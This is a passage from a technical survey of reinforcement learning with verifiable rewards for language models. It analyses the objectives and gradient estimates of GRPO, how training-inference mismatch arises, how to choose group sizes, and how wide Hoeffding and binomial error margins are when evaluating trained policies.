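When prompts do conflict, even a tiny step can reduce J. Suppose a policy has pass rates of 0.9 and 0.5 on two prompts, and slightly increasing one of the model's weights raises the first by 0.010 and lowers the second by 0.013. J falls by 0.0015. The arcsine objective multiplies the first change by 3.3 and the second by 2, so it rises by about 0.004, and GRPO would increase the weight. The plain likelihood-ratio surrogate has the same gradient as J at the sampling policy, but this no longer holds once the algorithm divides by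 the standard deviation.

### Filtering prompts

Dynamic sampling in DAPO discards groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail, which replaces D with a distribution that depends on the current policy. The average pass rate over the surviving prompts can move in the opposite direction to J. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, a policy always solves 40, never solves 30, and solves the other 30 half the time. J is 0.55, and the average over the 30 surviving prompts is 0.50. If the pass rate on ten of the solved prompts drops to 0.9, J falls to 0.54, but the average over surviving prompts rises to 0.60 because it now includes those ten.

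Filtering has a milder effect on the update itself. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing, so discarding them and refilling the batch multiplies the expected reward gradient by a constant without changing its direction. The unfiltered update already favours problems of medium difficulty.

Two variants do change the direction. Some training objectives include a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a masked objective that drops this penalty along with the reward term, so nothing directly limits changes to the policy on prompts that it always solves. A developer can also screen the training set once and permanently delete prompts. In a screening with eight attempts per prompt, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 has a 66% chance of failing all eight. Once it is deleted, the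 policy cannot learn from it, though it still counts towards J.

### Different software for sampling and training

Developers usually sample rollouts with one program, built for fast generation, and compute gradients with another. Both load the same weights, but they carry out the arithmetic differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. Zheng and colleagues therefore split each token's likelihood ratio into two factors. Let π_old be the sampling policy as the training program computes it, and μ the same policy as the sampling program runs it. Then

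π(y_t) / μ(y_t) = [ π_old(y_t) / μ(y_t) ] × [ π(y_t) / π_old(y_t) ]

where every probability is conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The first factor is the mismatch between the programs and the second is staleness, the change in the weights since sampling.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the logarithms of both. With a quantised sampler, which stores numbers at lower precision to save time, the mismatch stayed near 0.02 per token throughout training, or about 2% in the ratio. With a stale sampler, the part due to staleness grew about a hundredfold.

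Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, work out what the mismatch does to the objective if the algorithm ignores it. Let X be a token's term in the surrogate and v = μ/π_old the ratio of its probabilities under the two programs. Averaging X over the sampler's tokens is the same as averaging X·v over the tokens that the training program would have produced. Since v averages 1,

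E_μ[X] = E_{π_old}[X·v] = E_{π_old}[X] + Cov(X, v)

The covariance adds a term to the objective that has nothing to do with reward. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.022 where the training program has 0.020, the token appears 10% more often than it would at the probability used in the surrogate. These errors cancel if they are unrelated to X, but otherwise they push the policy in a particular direction, however many rollouts the developer collects.

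Dong and colleagues argue that this push can increase the mismatch itself. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems. Such a model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and a small numerical difference can change which ones are used. In one run they corrected the objective with capped importance weights, without changing the two programs. The mismatch still grew, but more slowly, and validation scores improved.

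They also found that tighter clipping went with faster growth. Clipping multiplies some tokens' terms by zero, which adds an unplanned term to the objective. In the most tightly clipped run, clipping affected only 0.24% of tokens early on and 0.35% by step 400. This evidence is a correlation across three settings on one model, so it is weaker than the comparison with and without the correction.

The mismatch also makes J ambiguous, because one set of weights defines two policies. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) argues that improving the sampling program's policy is what matters, since that is the policy users get.

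### Updates from old rollouts

How stale the rollouts become is mostly a design choice. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run split each large sample into 16 mini-batches, so by the last one, the weights that had generated the rollouts were 15 updates old. Training on rollouts from an earlier policy is called off-policy training, and Mroueh and colleagues study when it still improves the reward.

Their answer uses the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of answers. Let μ be the older sampling policy, π_k the current one and π the next one. For a given prompt, write p_π for the expected reward under π, and σ for the standard deviation of the reward under μ (the full statement adds a small constant inside it). For rewards between 0 and 1, their theorem gives

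p_π − p_{π_k} ≥ L_μ(π) − 2·((1 − σ)/σ)·TV(π, μ) − 2·TV(π_k, μ)

L_μ(π), the surrogate with whole-answer likelihood ratios and no clipping, equals (p_π − p_μ)/σ. Mroueh and colleagues draw three conditions from the theorem: the sampling policy must be close to the current one, the new policy must stay close to the sampling policy, and the reward must vary under the sampling policy. The last condition matters because (1 − σ)/σ is 1 at a pass rate of 0.5, about 9 at 0.01, and grows without limit as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1. They therefore mask prompts that are always or never solved.

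The paper concludes that maximising the right-hand side improves the policy, but with these constants the right-hand side cannot exceed zero (ignoring the small constant in σ). TV(π, μ) is at least p_π − p_μ, and σ is at most 0.5 for rewards between 0 and 1, so the first penalty is at least as large as L_μ(π). For example, let μ be the current policy with a pass rate of 0.5, and let π move a probability of 0.1 from wrong answers to right ones. The reward rises by 0.1, but the bound is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The theorem as stated therefore limits how much reward an update can lose but cannot guarantee a gain.

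Removing the two factors of 2 solves the problem. The inequality still holds without them because, for rewards between 0 and 1, the difference in expected reward between two policies is at most their total variation distance. In the example, it then gives 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, which is the true improvement. The three conditions stay the same.

Experiments disagree on how much a stale sampling policy harms training. Mroueh and colleagues refreshed the sampling policy only every few updates, so that weights were copied between machines less often, and found that this did as well as on-policy GRPO or better. Zheng and colleagues, who used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours to train a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, got the most stable training on-policy, with a correction for the mismatch between the sampling and training programs. Their off-policy runs needed both clipping and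 a method that fixes which sub-networks each token uses. That method introduces its own bias, because the policy it optimises differs slightly from the one the model would follow if its sub-networks weren't fixed.

### The case for surrogates

On a single prompt, a small enough on-policy step along the surrogate's expected gradient still raises the pass rate, with or without the division by the standard deviation. Suk and Duan work out how small the step has to be, measuring progress by the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)). To first order, the change in log-odds is the step size times the update's alignment with the direction that separates passing from failing answers. The error in this approximation is at most a constant times the square of the step size. The pass rate therefore improves when the step size is below a threshold set by the alignment and that constant. They also construct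 a case in which every update points in a helpful direction, but steps that are too large drive the pass rate to zero. The safe step size shrinks as answers get longer, which is a reason to divide by length despite the bias.

Part of the surrogate's design is meant to reduce noise. Subtracting the group mean usually lowers the variance of the gradient and, as the derivation of the arcsine objective showed, does not change its expected value. Small groups complicate this, as the next section explains. Statisticians have long used the arcsine to transform success rates because the variance of arcsin(√p̂), where p̂ is the share of successes in M trials, is about 1/(4M) whatever the true rate. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open whether this property makes training more stable. They also cite a large study in which a method that does not divide by the standard deviation was competitive with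 GRPO.

A developer may also want to optimise something other than J, which weights a given rise in pass rate equally for every prompt. If users will make eight attempts at each problem and keep one that works, raising a pass rate from 0.1 to 0.2 helps them far more than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to compute sums of two products. Training for success within several attempts raised pass@k at large k and lowered it at small k.

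This does not justify GRPO's particular weighting, though. In the two-prompt example, pass@8 is above 0.999 for the policy with pass rates of 0.7 and 0.7, and 0.986 for the other. Pass@8 therefore ranks the first policy higher, as J does, whereas the arcsine ranks the second higher. The arcsine's ranking would suit a user who needs all eight attempts to succeed, which happens 6% of the time with the first policy and 50% with the second. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these rescalings to the plain pass rate, and expect the best choice to depend on the task.

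## Estimating the surrogate from a few sampled answers

The arcsine objective assumes a group so large that its mean reward equals the pass rate. With eight rollouts, the mean is only an estimate of the pass rate, and GRPO compares each rollout's reward with a mean that includes that reward.

This makes the rollouts' contributions depend on each other. In the earlier group where two of eight passed, each pass had an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If one of the failures had passed instead, the advantages of the other seven rollouts would have changed too, to 1.29 for a pass and −0.77 for a failure. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of bounded terms strays from its expected value, requires independent terms, so it does not apply directly within a group. (Groups for different prompts are still independent of each other, for a given policy.)

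The shared baseline also shrinks the expected gradient to 7/8 of ∇p, ignoring the division by the standard deviation, because each rollout's own reward makes up an eighth of the group mean subtracted from it. A leave-one-out baseline, which compares each rollout with the mean of the other seven, removes this bias. The two versions differ only by a constant factor, which a developer can absorb into the step size.

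### Groups that carry no signal

For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05, all eight rollouts fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and those groups contribute nothing to the update. The chance of at least one success in a group is the prompt's pass@G, which *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) uses to argue against giving every prompt the same group size. At a pass rate of 0.05, it takes 59 rollouts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

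*Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) calculates how many rollouts it takes to replace the silent groups, as DAPO's dynamic sampling does. If a fraction Φ of groups contain both passes and failures, filling a batch with B such groups takes about B·G/Φ rollouts. For 16 prompts with pass rates of 0.05, that is about 380 rollouts instead of 128.

Silent groups do not bias a gradient estimate that subtracts only the leave-one-out mean. The estimate averages to ∇p with their zeros included, so the groups that contain a success compensate with larger updates. For a hard prompt, this makes the estimate noisy, because the few groups that happen to contain a success determine the whole update.

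Easy prompts waste rollouts in a different way. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a question where two to four rollouts already include both right and wrong answers, so the rest of the eight add little. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts into bins by difficulty and varies the number of rollouts between bins, while keeping the average per prompt fixed, for example at four. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* instead uses the outcomes of the first rollouts to guide the rest, which can bias the estimated pass rate. If a developer samples a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 until the first success, the share of passes in the group averages 0.16.

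### The gradient as an average over pairs

Independence does not hold for single rollouts, but the theory of U-statistics, which Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948, covers estimates of this kind. A second-order U-statistic is the average of a symmetric function h over all pairs of observations. For example, h(a, b) = (a − b)²/2 gives the usual sample variance, which divides by one less than the sample size.

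Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the GRPO gradient has this form if it uses the leave-one-out baseline and does not divide by the standard deviation. Write sᵢ for ∇log π(yᵢ | x), the direction in which the weights should move to make answer yᵢ more probable. The estimate is the average of sᵢ·(rᵢ − mean of the other rewards). The bracket equals the average of rᵢ − rⱼ over all the other rollouts j, so each pair of rollouts appears twice in the sum, once as sᵢ(rᵢ − rⱼ) and once as sⱼ(rⱼ − rᵢ). Adding the two gives

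ĝ = average over all pairs of ½·(sᵢ − sⱼ)·(rᵢ − rⱼ)

With 0/1 rewards, a pair of answers contributes only if one passed and the other failed, and it then pushes the policy towards the passing answer and away from the failing one. If two of eight answers pass, 12 of the 28 pairs contribute, and if all eight fail, none do.

Hoeffding's decomposition splits any such average into three uncorrelated parts. Here they are:

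- the true gradient, ∇p;
- an average of G independent terms with mean zero, each equal to sᵢ·(rᵢ − p) − ∇p;
- a remainder that comes from interactions within pairs and shrinks faster as G grows.

The first two parts add up to the estimate GRPO would produce with the true pass rate as its baseline. Zhou and colleagues call this estimate the oracle. No one can compute it because the pass rate is unknown, but proximal policy optimisation trains its second network to approximate that rate.

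### How close GRPO comes to the oracle

For rewards within a fixed range, the mean squared error of GRPO's gradient on one prompt is

V/G + O(1/G²)

where V/G is the oracle's own error and the second term is the price of estimating the baseline. For a sense of the sizes, take a policy with a single adjustable weight, the log-odds of passing. Its true gradient is p(1 − p), and all the errors have exact formulas. At a pass rate of 0.25 they come to:

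| Baseline | Mean squared error, G = 8 | Mean squared error, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0132 | 0.00165 |
| Mean of the other rollouts | 0.0071 | 0.00075 |
| True pass rate (oracle) | 0.0059 | 0.00073 |

Not knowing the pass rate raises the error by 21% with eight rollouts and by 2% with 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They estimated gradients on 500 arithmetic questions for three versions of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The estimate without a baseline had the largest error at every group size. GRPO's error was close to the oracle's at G = 8 and nearly indistinguishable from it at 32 and 64.

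They also prove that, as G grows, no baseline that depends only on the prompt does better than GRPO's, assuming that the squared length of sᵢ is uncorrelated with the reward for a given prompt. The one-weight policy violates this assumption, and a constant baseline of 0.75 does better than the oracle there, because every rollout then gives exactly the true gradient of 0.1875. The assumption is doubtful for language models too, since longer answers tend to have longer gradient vectors and wrong answers often differ in length from right ones. Zhou and colleagues defend it by citing the success of algorithms that use the expected reward as their baseline, which is fairly indirect evidence.

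### A rule for the group size

A developer with a fixed number of rollouts per update can spend them on many prompts or on large groups. For B prompts with G rollouts each, the error of the whole batch's gradient has the form

c₁/B + c₂/(B·G) + c₃/(B·G²)

The constant c₁ measures how much the true gradient varies between prompts, c₂ is the oracle's rollout noise, and c₃ belongs to the estimated baseline. If the budget is S = B·G, this becomes (c₁·G + c₂ + c₃/G)/S. The first term favours small groups and the last favours large ones, and the best compromise is

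G* = √(c₃/c₁)

The budget has dropped out, so the rule implies that a developer who doubles the number of rollouts should double the number of prompts and leave the group size alone. (Splitting rollouts between prompts when evaluating a finished policy is a different problem, which the next section takes up.)

To relate gradient error to final reward, Zhou and colleagues assume that the expected reward is smooth in the weights and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the shortfall from the best achievable reward. This condition rules out plateaus where the policy is poor but the gradient is tiny, yet RLVR has such plateaus. For example, at a pass rate of 0.01, the one-weight policy has a squared gradient of about 0.0001 and a shortfall of 0.99.

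The rule also picks the group size that minimises an upper bound on the shortfall, and the paper acknowledges that this size may not minimise the shortfall itself. The theory gives c₃ only up to an unknown factor, so the formula cannot give a value for the best G without further measurement. Its testable prediction is that the best G stays the same when the budget or the length of training changes.

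In the first of two experiments that tested this, Zhou and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They used 1,024 rollouts per update and group sizes from 4 to 128, and ran each setting five times. Groups of 32 had the highest average test accuracy at every checkpoint except the earliest, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

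In the second experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems from MATH, once per setting. The best group size was 64 with 1,024 or 2,048 rollouts per update and 128 with 4,096. They suspect that it shifted because the number of training prompts is finite, which their theory ignores. The shift could also be due to chance. With 1,024 rollouts, accuracy was 76.8%, 74.9%, 77.5%, 76.3%, 78.2% and 77.4% at group sizes of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, and a smooth trade-off between prompts and rollouts would not make it rise and fall repeatedly. The experiments are compatible with a constant best group size but hardly establish one.

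The theory treats the prompts in each batch as new draws from a distribution. When the prompts come from a finite training set, as they nearly always do, its guarantees hold for that set. A policy that met all the assumptions would therefore approach the best achievable Ĵ_m but could still have a large prompt error.

### What GRPO optimises with eight rollouts

The original GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which depends on all the rollouts at once, so its gradient is not exactly a U-statistic. Zhou and colleagues show that it approaches one as G grows, provided that pass rates stay away from 0 and 1. This result doesn't cover small groups on hard prompts, where pass rates are close to 0.

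A theorem by Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, helps here. (This is a different Zheng from the lead author of *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*.) It covers updates that multiply the passing answers' gradients by a number depending only on K, how many rollouts in the group passed. The expected update is then ∇p times a weight that depends on p, and the weight is an average over the possible success counts of the other G − 1 rollouts. The same argument extends to GRPO's failing answers. If a(k) and b(k) are the advantages of a pass and a failure in a group with k passes, and M is the number of passes among the other rollouts, the weight on ∇p is the expected value of a(M + 1) − b(M). For on-policy updates without clipping or division by length, this gives:

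| Pass rate | Weight on ∇p, unlimited rollouts | Weight on ∇p, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 10 | 2.6 |

With eight rollouts, the weight never exceeds √7 ≈ 2.65, however low the pass rate, because most groups on a very hard prompt contain no correct answers and so contribute no gradient. GRPO in practice is therefore closer to maximising J than the arcsine objective suggests. With G = 2, the weight is 1 at every pass rate and the expected update is exactly the gradient of J. The earlier reversal on two prompts still occurs at G = 8, but only narrowly. The surrogate is 1.43 for the policy with pass rates of 0.7 and 0.7, and 1.44 for the one with 1.0 and 0.36.

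### The objective and the observed update

The weight on ∇p describes the average over all the groups that a prompt might produce. The optimiser sees one group at a time, and Zheng argues that researchers often confuse the two. *RL2ML* studies a family of objectives in which the weight is approximately p^(−γ). Setting γ = 0 gives J and γ = 1 approximates log p, while values above 1 favour hard prompts even more. For each γ and group size, Zheng derives an update whose expected value is exactly the gradient of a finite-group version of the objective:

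update = α_K · (average of sᵢ over the passing rollouts)

If K of the G sampled answers pass, the update scale α_K is K/G for γ = 0, always 1 for γ = 1, and (G + 1)/(K + 1) for γ = 2. When one of eight answers passes, these scales are 0.125, 1 and 4.5.

With γ = 1 and eight rollouts per group, a hard prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 gets a weight of 6.7 on ∇p, compared with 20 for unlimited rollouts. The weight is 6.7 because about 34% of groups contain a pass, and in those groups the average gradient of the passing answers has expected value ∇p/p, or 20·∇p. The scale is 1 for every group with at least one success, regardless of how many rollouts passed. Above γ = 1, groups with fewer successes get a larger scale.

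Zheng splits the variance of the update into two parts:

variance = Var(α_K)·‖μ‖² + E[α_K²/K]·tr(Σ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of sᵢ among passing answers, and groups without a pass count as zero. The first part comes from the random number of successes and the second from differences between successful answers. Both grow with γ, and fastest at low pass rates. Part of this growth is harmless, because the update itself gets larger and a smaller step size would compensate. What a smaller step cannot fix is the balance between prompts. Suppose a batch has one prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 and another with 0.5, and set ‖μ‖² = tr(Σ) = 1 for both, as Zheng does to plot the variance. The hard prompt's shares are then:

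| γ | Share of the expected update's size | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 12% |
| 1 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 42% | 81% |

Moving towards hard prompts thus increases the noise more than it increases the emphasis on those prompts. Zheng concludes that the best γ depends on the evaluation measure, the noise and how easily each prompt's pass rate can change, and that the value closest to maximum likelihood is not necessarily the best. The paper supports this with derivations and stylised curves, without training runs.

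*RL2ML* also shows that all-failure groups can still contribute to the update. Subtracting 1 from every rollout's coefficient leaves the expected update unchanged, since sᵢ averages to zero under the policy. Every answer in an all-failure group then gets an advantage of −1 and becomes less probable. These groups contribute nothing in GRPO because of its choice of baseline.

### Keeping more of the likelihood ratio

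Finite groups also limit how much of the surrogate bias a developer can remove. The per-token surrogate leaves out the likelihood ratio of the later tokens. Restoring it would make the surrogate exact but bring back the huge variance. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Yoon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that keeps only the ratios of the next N − 1 tokens. N = 1 is the usual surrogate, and setting N to the answer's length T includes the ratios of all later tokens. In the last row of the earlier two-token example, N = 2 gives the correct change of −0.15 instead of +0.05.

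Their main theorem bounds the improvement on one prompt. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that every token's likelihood ratio is within ε of 1. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token probabilities in any context, and L̂_N the N-step surrogate estimated from G rollouts. For a policy π fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − α,

p_π − p_μ ≥ L̂_N(π) − 2(T − N)(T − N + 1)·D² − B_N·√(2·log(1/α)/G)

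where B_N = ε · Σ_t (1 + ε)^min(N−1, T−t), summed over the T tokens.

The first penalty covers truncation bias, the error from the ratios that the surrogate still omits, and it falls as N grows. The second covers sampling error and comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies because this surrogate multiplies the ratios by raw rewards, so each rollout gives one independent term. B_N, the largest absolute value a term can take, rises with N because each additional ratio can multiply the term by up to 1 + ε. The training algorithm uses rewards centred on the group mean, so the theorem covers a simpler estimate than the one that updates the model.

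### A penalty of 173 on a reward between 0 and 1

For answers of 1,000 tokens, with ε = 0.2, N = 1, G = 8 and α = 0.05, every exponent in B₁ is zero, so B₁ = 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. The square-root factor is √(2 × 2.996/8) = 0.865. The sampling penalty is therefore 200 × 0.865 ≈ 173, while a change in expected reward cannot exceed 1.

Reducing this penalty to 1 would take about 240,000 rollouts on a single prompt. Yoon and colleagues trained with eight rollouts per prompt and answers of up to 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. The penalty grows in proportion to answer length.

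The truncation penalty is larger still. With ratios within 0.2 of 1, D can be as high as 0.1, which gives:

| N | Truncation penalty | Sampling penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,980 | 173 | 20,153 |
| 2 | 19,940 | 208 | 20,148 |
| 4 | 19,860 | 299 | 20,159 |
| 8 | 19,701 | 618 | 20,319 |

L̂₁ is at most 200, so at N = 1 the theorem guarantees at best that the reward changes by more than −19,953, which is vacuous as a certificate for an update.

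Much of the size comes from B₁ allowing for the worst case, an answer in which all 1,000 ratios deviate by 0.2 in the same direction. If the deviations were independent with a standard deviation of 0.2, their sum would typically be about 6. Yoon and colleagues measured an average deviation of only 0.028 during training. Even if 0.028 were the maximum, the sampling penalty would be 24 and the truncation penalty could reach about 390.

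Even with a tighter calculation, the theorem would apply only to a policy chosen without looking at the rollouts, whereas training uses those rollouts to choose the next policy. The theorem also covers only a single prompt, so it gives no information about the prompt error.

The formula is more useful for predicting how the errors change with N. A larger N reduces truncation bias but increases sampling error, and it helps more when the policies are close and the ratios are stable. Yoon and colleagues computed both errors exactly in a toy problem with three tokens and answers of length seven, and the bias fell and the variance rose with N as predicted. The theorem does not reliably locate the best N. The total in the table is lowest at N = 2, but the differences are tiny compared with the penalties themselves, and a smaller D would change the ranking.

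When training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, N = 4 did best and every N above 1 beat N = 1. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 30.7% with N = 4, 27.9% with N = 1 and 26.4% with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5% on the same benchmarks with N = 8, 50.1% with N = 1 and 46.1% with GRPO. The advantage of N = 4 may be slightly inflated, because it was the best of several values compared on benchmark scores. The runs also clipped the product of later ratios to between 0.8 and 1.4, which prevents the exponential growth that makes large N so unfavourable in the theorem.

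## Bounds for a policy that does not depend on the test prompts

In the calculation above, Hoeffding's inequality gave a useless bound because a single term of the surrogate could be as large as 200. A verifier's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the same inequality gives margins of a few percentage points for average rewards, provided the policy does not depend on the prompts in the average. A policy fixed in advance meets this condition, and so does a trained policy scored on a held-out set.

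### Hoeffding's inequality

Let Z₁, …, Z_N be independent random quantities between a and b, with average Z̄, and let μ be the expected value of that average. The quantities need not have the same distribution. For any t > 0,

P( |Z̄ − μ| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp( −2Nt² / (b − a)² )

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives a margin that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

|Z̄ − μ| ≤ (b − a)·√( log(2/δ) / (2N) )

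The logarithm is natural, and at 95% confidence log(2/δ) is 3.689. The proof has four steps:

1. For any λ > 0, Z̄ − μ reaches t exactly when exp(λN(Z̄ − μ)) reaches exp(λNt). A non-negative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its expected value divided by c (Markov's inequality), so the chance is at most E[exp(λN(Z̄ − μ))] / exp(λNt).
2. The exponential of a sum is a product. Because the terms are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, one factor per term.
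3. Each factor is at most exp(λ²(b − a)²/8). The factor's logarithm is 0 with slope 0 at λ = 0, and its second derivative is always the variance of some distribution between a and b, which cannot exceed (b − a)²/4.
4. The chance is therefore at most exp(−λNt + Nλ²(b − a)²/8). This is smallest at λ = 4t/(b − a)², where it equals exp(−2Nt²/(b − a)²). The same argument for deviations below the mean supplies the factor of 2.

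Step 3 allows for the largest variance that the range permits, so the inequality is conservative. For a deterministic policy that solves half of the problems in the source, the upper bound on the probability of scoring 60 or more on 100 problems is 13.5%, while the true probability is 2.8%.

### Prompts first, then rollouts

Tang and colleagues apply the inequality once to each part of the generalisation gap. Given the prompts, the mn rewards are independent and their average has expected value Ĵ_m, which gives a margin for the rollout error with N = mn. The pass rates p(x₁), …, p(x_m) are also independent numbers between 0 and 1, with expected value J, which gives a margin for the prompt error with N = m. If each margin may fail with probability δ/2, both hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and

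|Ĵ_{m,n} − J| ≤ √( log(4/δ) / (2m) ) + √( log(4/δ) / (2mn) )

At 95% confidence, log(4/δ) is 4.382. With 1,000 prompts and eight rollouts each, the two terms are 4.68 and 1.65 points, or about 6.3 in total. Using the same 8,000 rollouts on 8,000 prompts, one each, makes both terms 1.65 points, or about 3.3 in total.

More rollouts shrink only the second term. Zhu and colleagues recommend making n at least proportional to m, so that the rollout error becomes negligible. With 1,000 rollouts on each of 1,000 prompts, the second term falls to 0.15 points, but the total is still 4.8 points.

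Applying the inequality once gives a smaller margin. Each prompt's average over its n rollouts lies between 0 and 1 and has expected value J, and the m averages are independent. Using log(2/δ) and N = m, the margin is 4.3 points for 1,000 prompts, whatever n is, and 1.5 points for 8,000 prompts with one rollout each. The two-step version is looser but shows where the error comes from.

The single step is not valid for all 8,000 answers from 1,000 prompts, because answers to the same prompt share its difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that a standard error pooled over all answers is invalid for this reason. Applying the step anyway would again give a 95% margin of 1.5 points. If a deterministic policy solves half of the source, its eight answers to each prompt are identical, so its score is an average of 1,000 results and has a standard deviation of 1.58 points.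 The score would then miss the policy's true success rate by more than 1.5 points about a third of the time, rather than at most 5% of the time.

### Margins for a held-out set

Even with unlimited rollouts, a test set of 30 problems has a two-sided Hoeffding margin of √(3.689/60), or about 25 points. For 500 problems, the size of MATH-500, the margin is about 6 points. These margins apply to the whole source only if the problems are drawn at random from it.

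When each problem gets one answer and the reward is 0 or 1, a binomial calculation gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. The number of passes follows a binomial distribution with success probability exactly J, however much the pass rates vary between problems. If 27 of 30 answers pass, the exact 95% interval runs from 73.5% to 97.9%, whereas Hoeffding's lower limit is only 65%. The difference is greatest when the pass rate is near 0 or 1. After 500 passes out of 500, the binomial lower limit is 99.3% and the Hoeffding limit is 93.9%.

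With several rollouts per problem, the count of passes is no longer binomial, but the variance of the score still splits into two parts:

Var(Ĵ_{m,n}) = ( V_prompt + V_rollout/n ) / m

V_prompt is the variance of the pass rate across prompts, and V_rollout is the average of p(1 − p). Miller works through the case of pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, where V_prompt is 1/12 and V_rollout is 1/6. Going from one rollout to two cuts the variance by a third, four rollouts halve it, and no number of rollouts can cut it by more than two thirds. If the score is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for large test sets, the 95% margin is 1.96 standard deviations. The methods then compare as follows, in percentage points:

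| Prompts × rollouts | Two Hoeffding steps | One Hoeffding step on prompt averages | Normal approximation, evenly spread pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 9.4 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 × 8 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 × unlimited | 4.7 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 × 1 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The normal approximation is unreliable for small test sets and for scores near 0 or 1. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance but holds at any sample size. For 1,000 prompts with eight rollouts, it gives a bound of 2.9 points if the variance is known, and a slightly larger one if the developer estimates it. The inequality improves on Hoeffding's only when the variance is well below its maximum of 1/4.

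Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token, also removes the rollout error, but Miller advises against it. It changes the policy, so it may change J, and it can increase the prompt error. In a true/false test with pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, every pass rate above 0.5 becomes 1 and the rest become 0, which triples V_prompt from 1/12 to 1/4.

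All these formulas use the number of independent prompts, which may be smaller than the number of questions in a test set. MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 school-level mathematics problems in different languages. For one Anthropic model, Miller calculates a standard error of 0.86 points if all the questions are treated as independent and 1.62 points if the calculation accounts for translations of the same problem. The same caution applies to datasets with several rewritten versions of each problem.

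### Comparing two policies on the same problems

Developers usually want to know how much training improved a model, and they can score the model before and after training on the same held-out problems. The difference on each problem lies between −1 and 1, so the Hoeffding margin doubles, to about 12 points for 500 problems. The actual variance is often much smaller, because the two policies tend to find the same problems hard. With evenly spread pass rates, unlimited rollouts and a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of pass rates, the normal margin for 500 problems is 2.5 points, compared with 3.6 if each policy had its own 500 problems. (Miller says that this correlation reduces the variance by a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.)

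*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares many pairs of models this way and finds that rollout error usually exceeds prompt error when both models answer the same problems. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to find the difference significant. Pairing the problems and averaging over many rollouts lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Extra rollouts therefore help to compare models on a fixed benchmark, even though they leave the prompt error of each score unchanged.

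Wang also points out a limitation of validation curves, which plot the scores of successive checkpoints on the same questions. Rollout error shows up as jitter in the curve, but prompt error, which comes from having drawn these particular questions, does not, so a smooth curve could in principle have a large prompt error. In one of Wang's examples, which compares two runs on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the prompt error of the difference was only about a sixth of the rollout error. Averaging the results over five consecutive checkpoints then raised the difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

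### A learned reward and a penalty

Tang and colleagues' main fixed-policy theorem covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward model can be wrong and the objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty is β times the log-ratio

ℓ(x, y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

whose average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A few answers can have enormous log-ratios, so developers often clip ℓ to between −τ and τ. This differs from GRPO's clipping, which compares the policy with the one that sampled the batch.

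The target is the expected true reward minus the unclipped penalty. The measured objective uses the reward model, the clipped penalty and finite samples. Write S for the two-step sampling margin from earlier, √(log(4/δ)/(2m)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2mn)). For a fixed policy, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the measured and target objectives is at most

(1 + 2βτ)·S + C·√MSE + β·E[ |ℓ − ℓ_τ| ]

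- The first term is the sampling error. Each rollout now contributes a reward minus a penalty, which lies in an interval of length 1 + 2βτ, so Hoeffding's margin widens by that factor. With β = 0.05 and τ = 10, it doubles.
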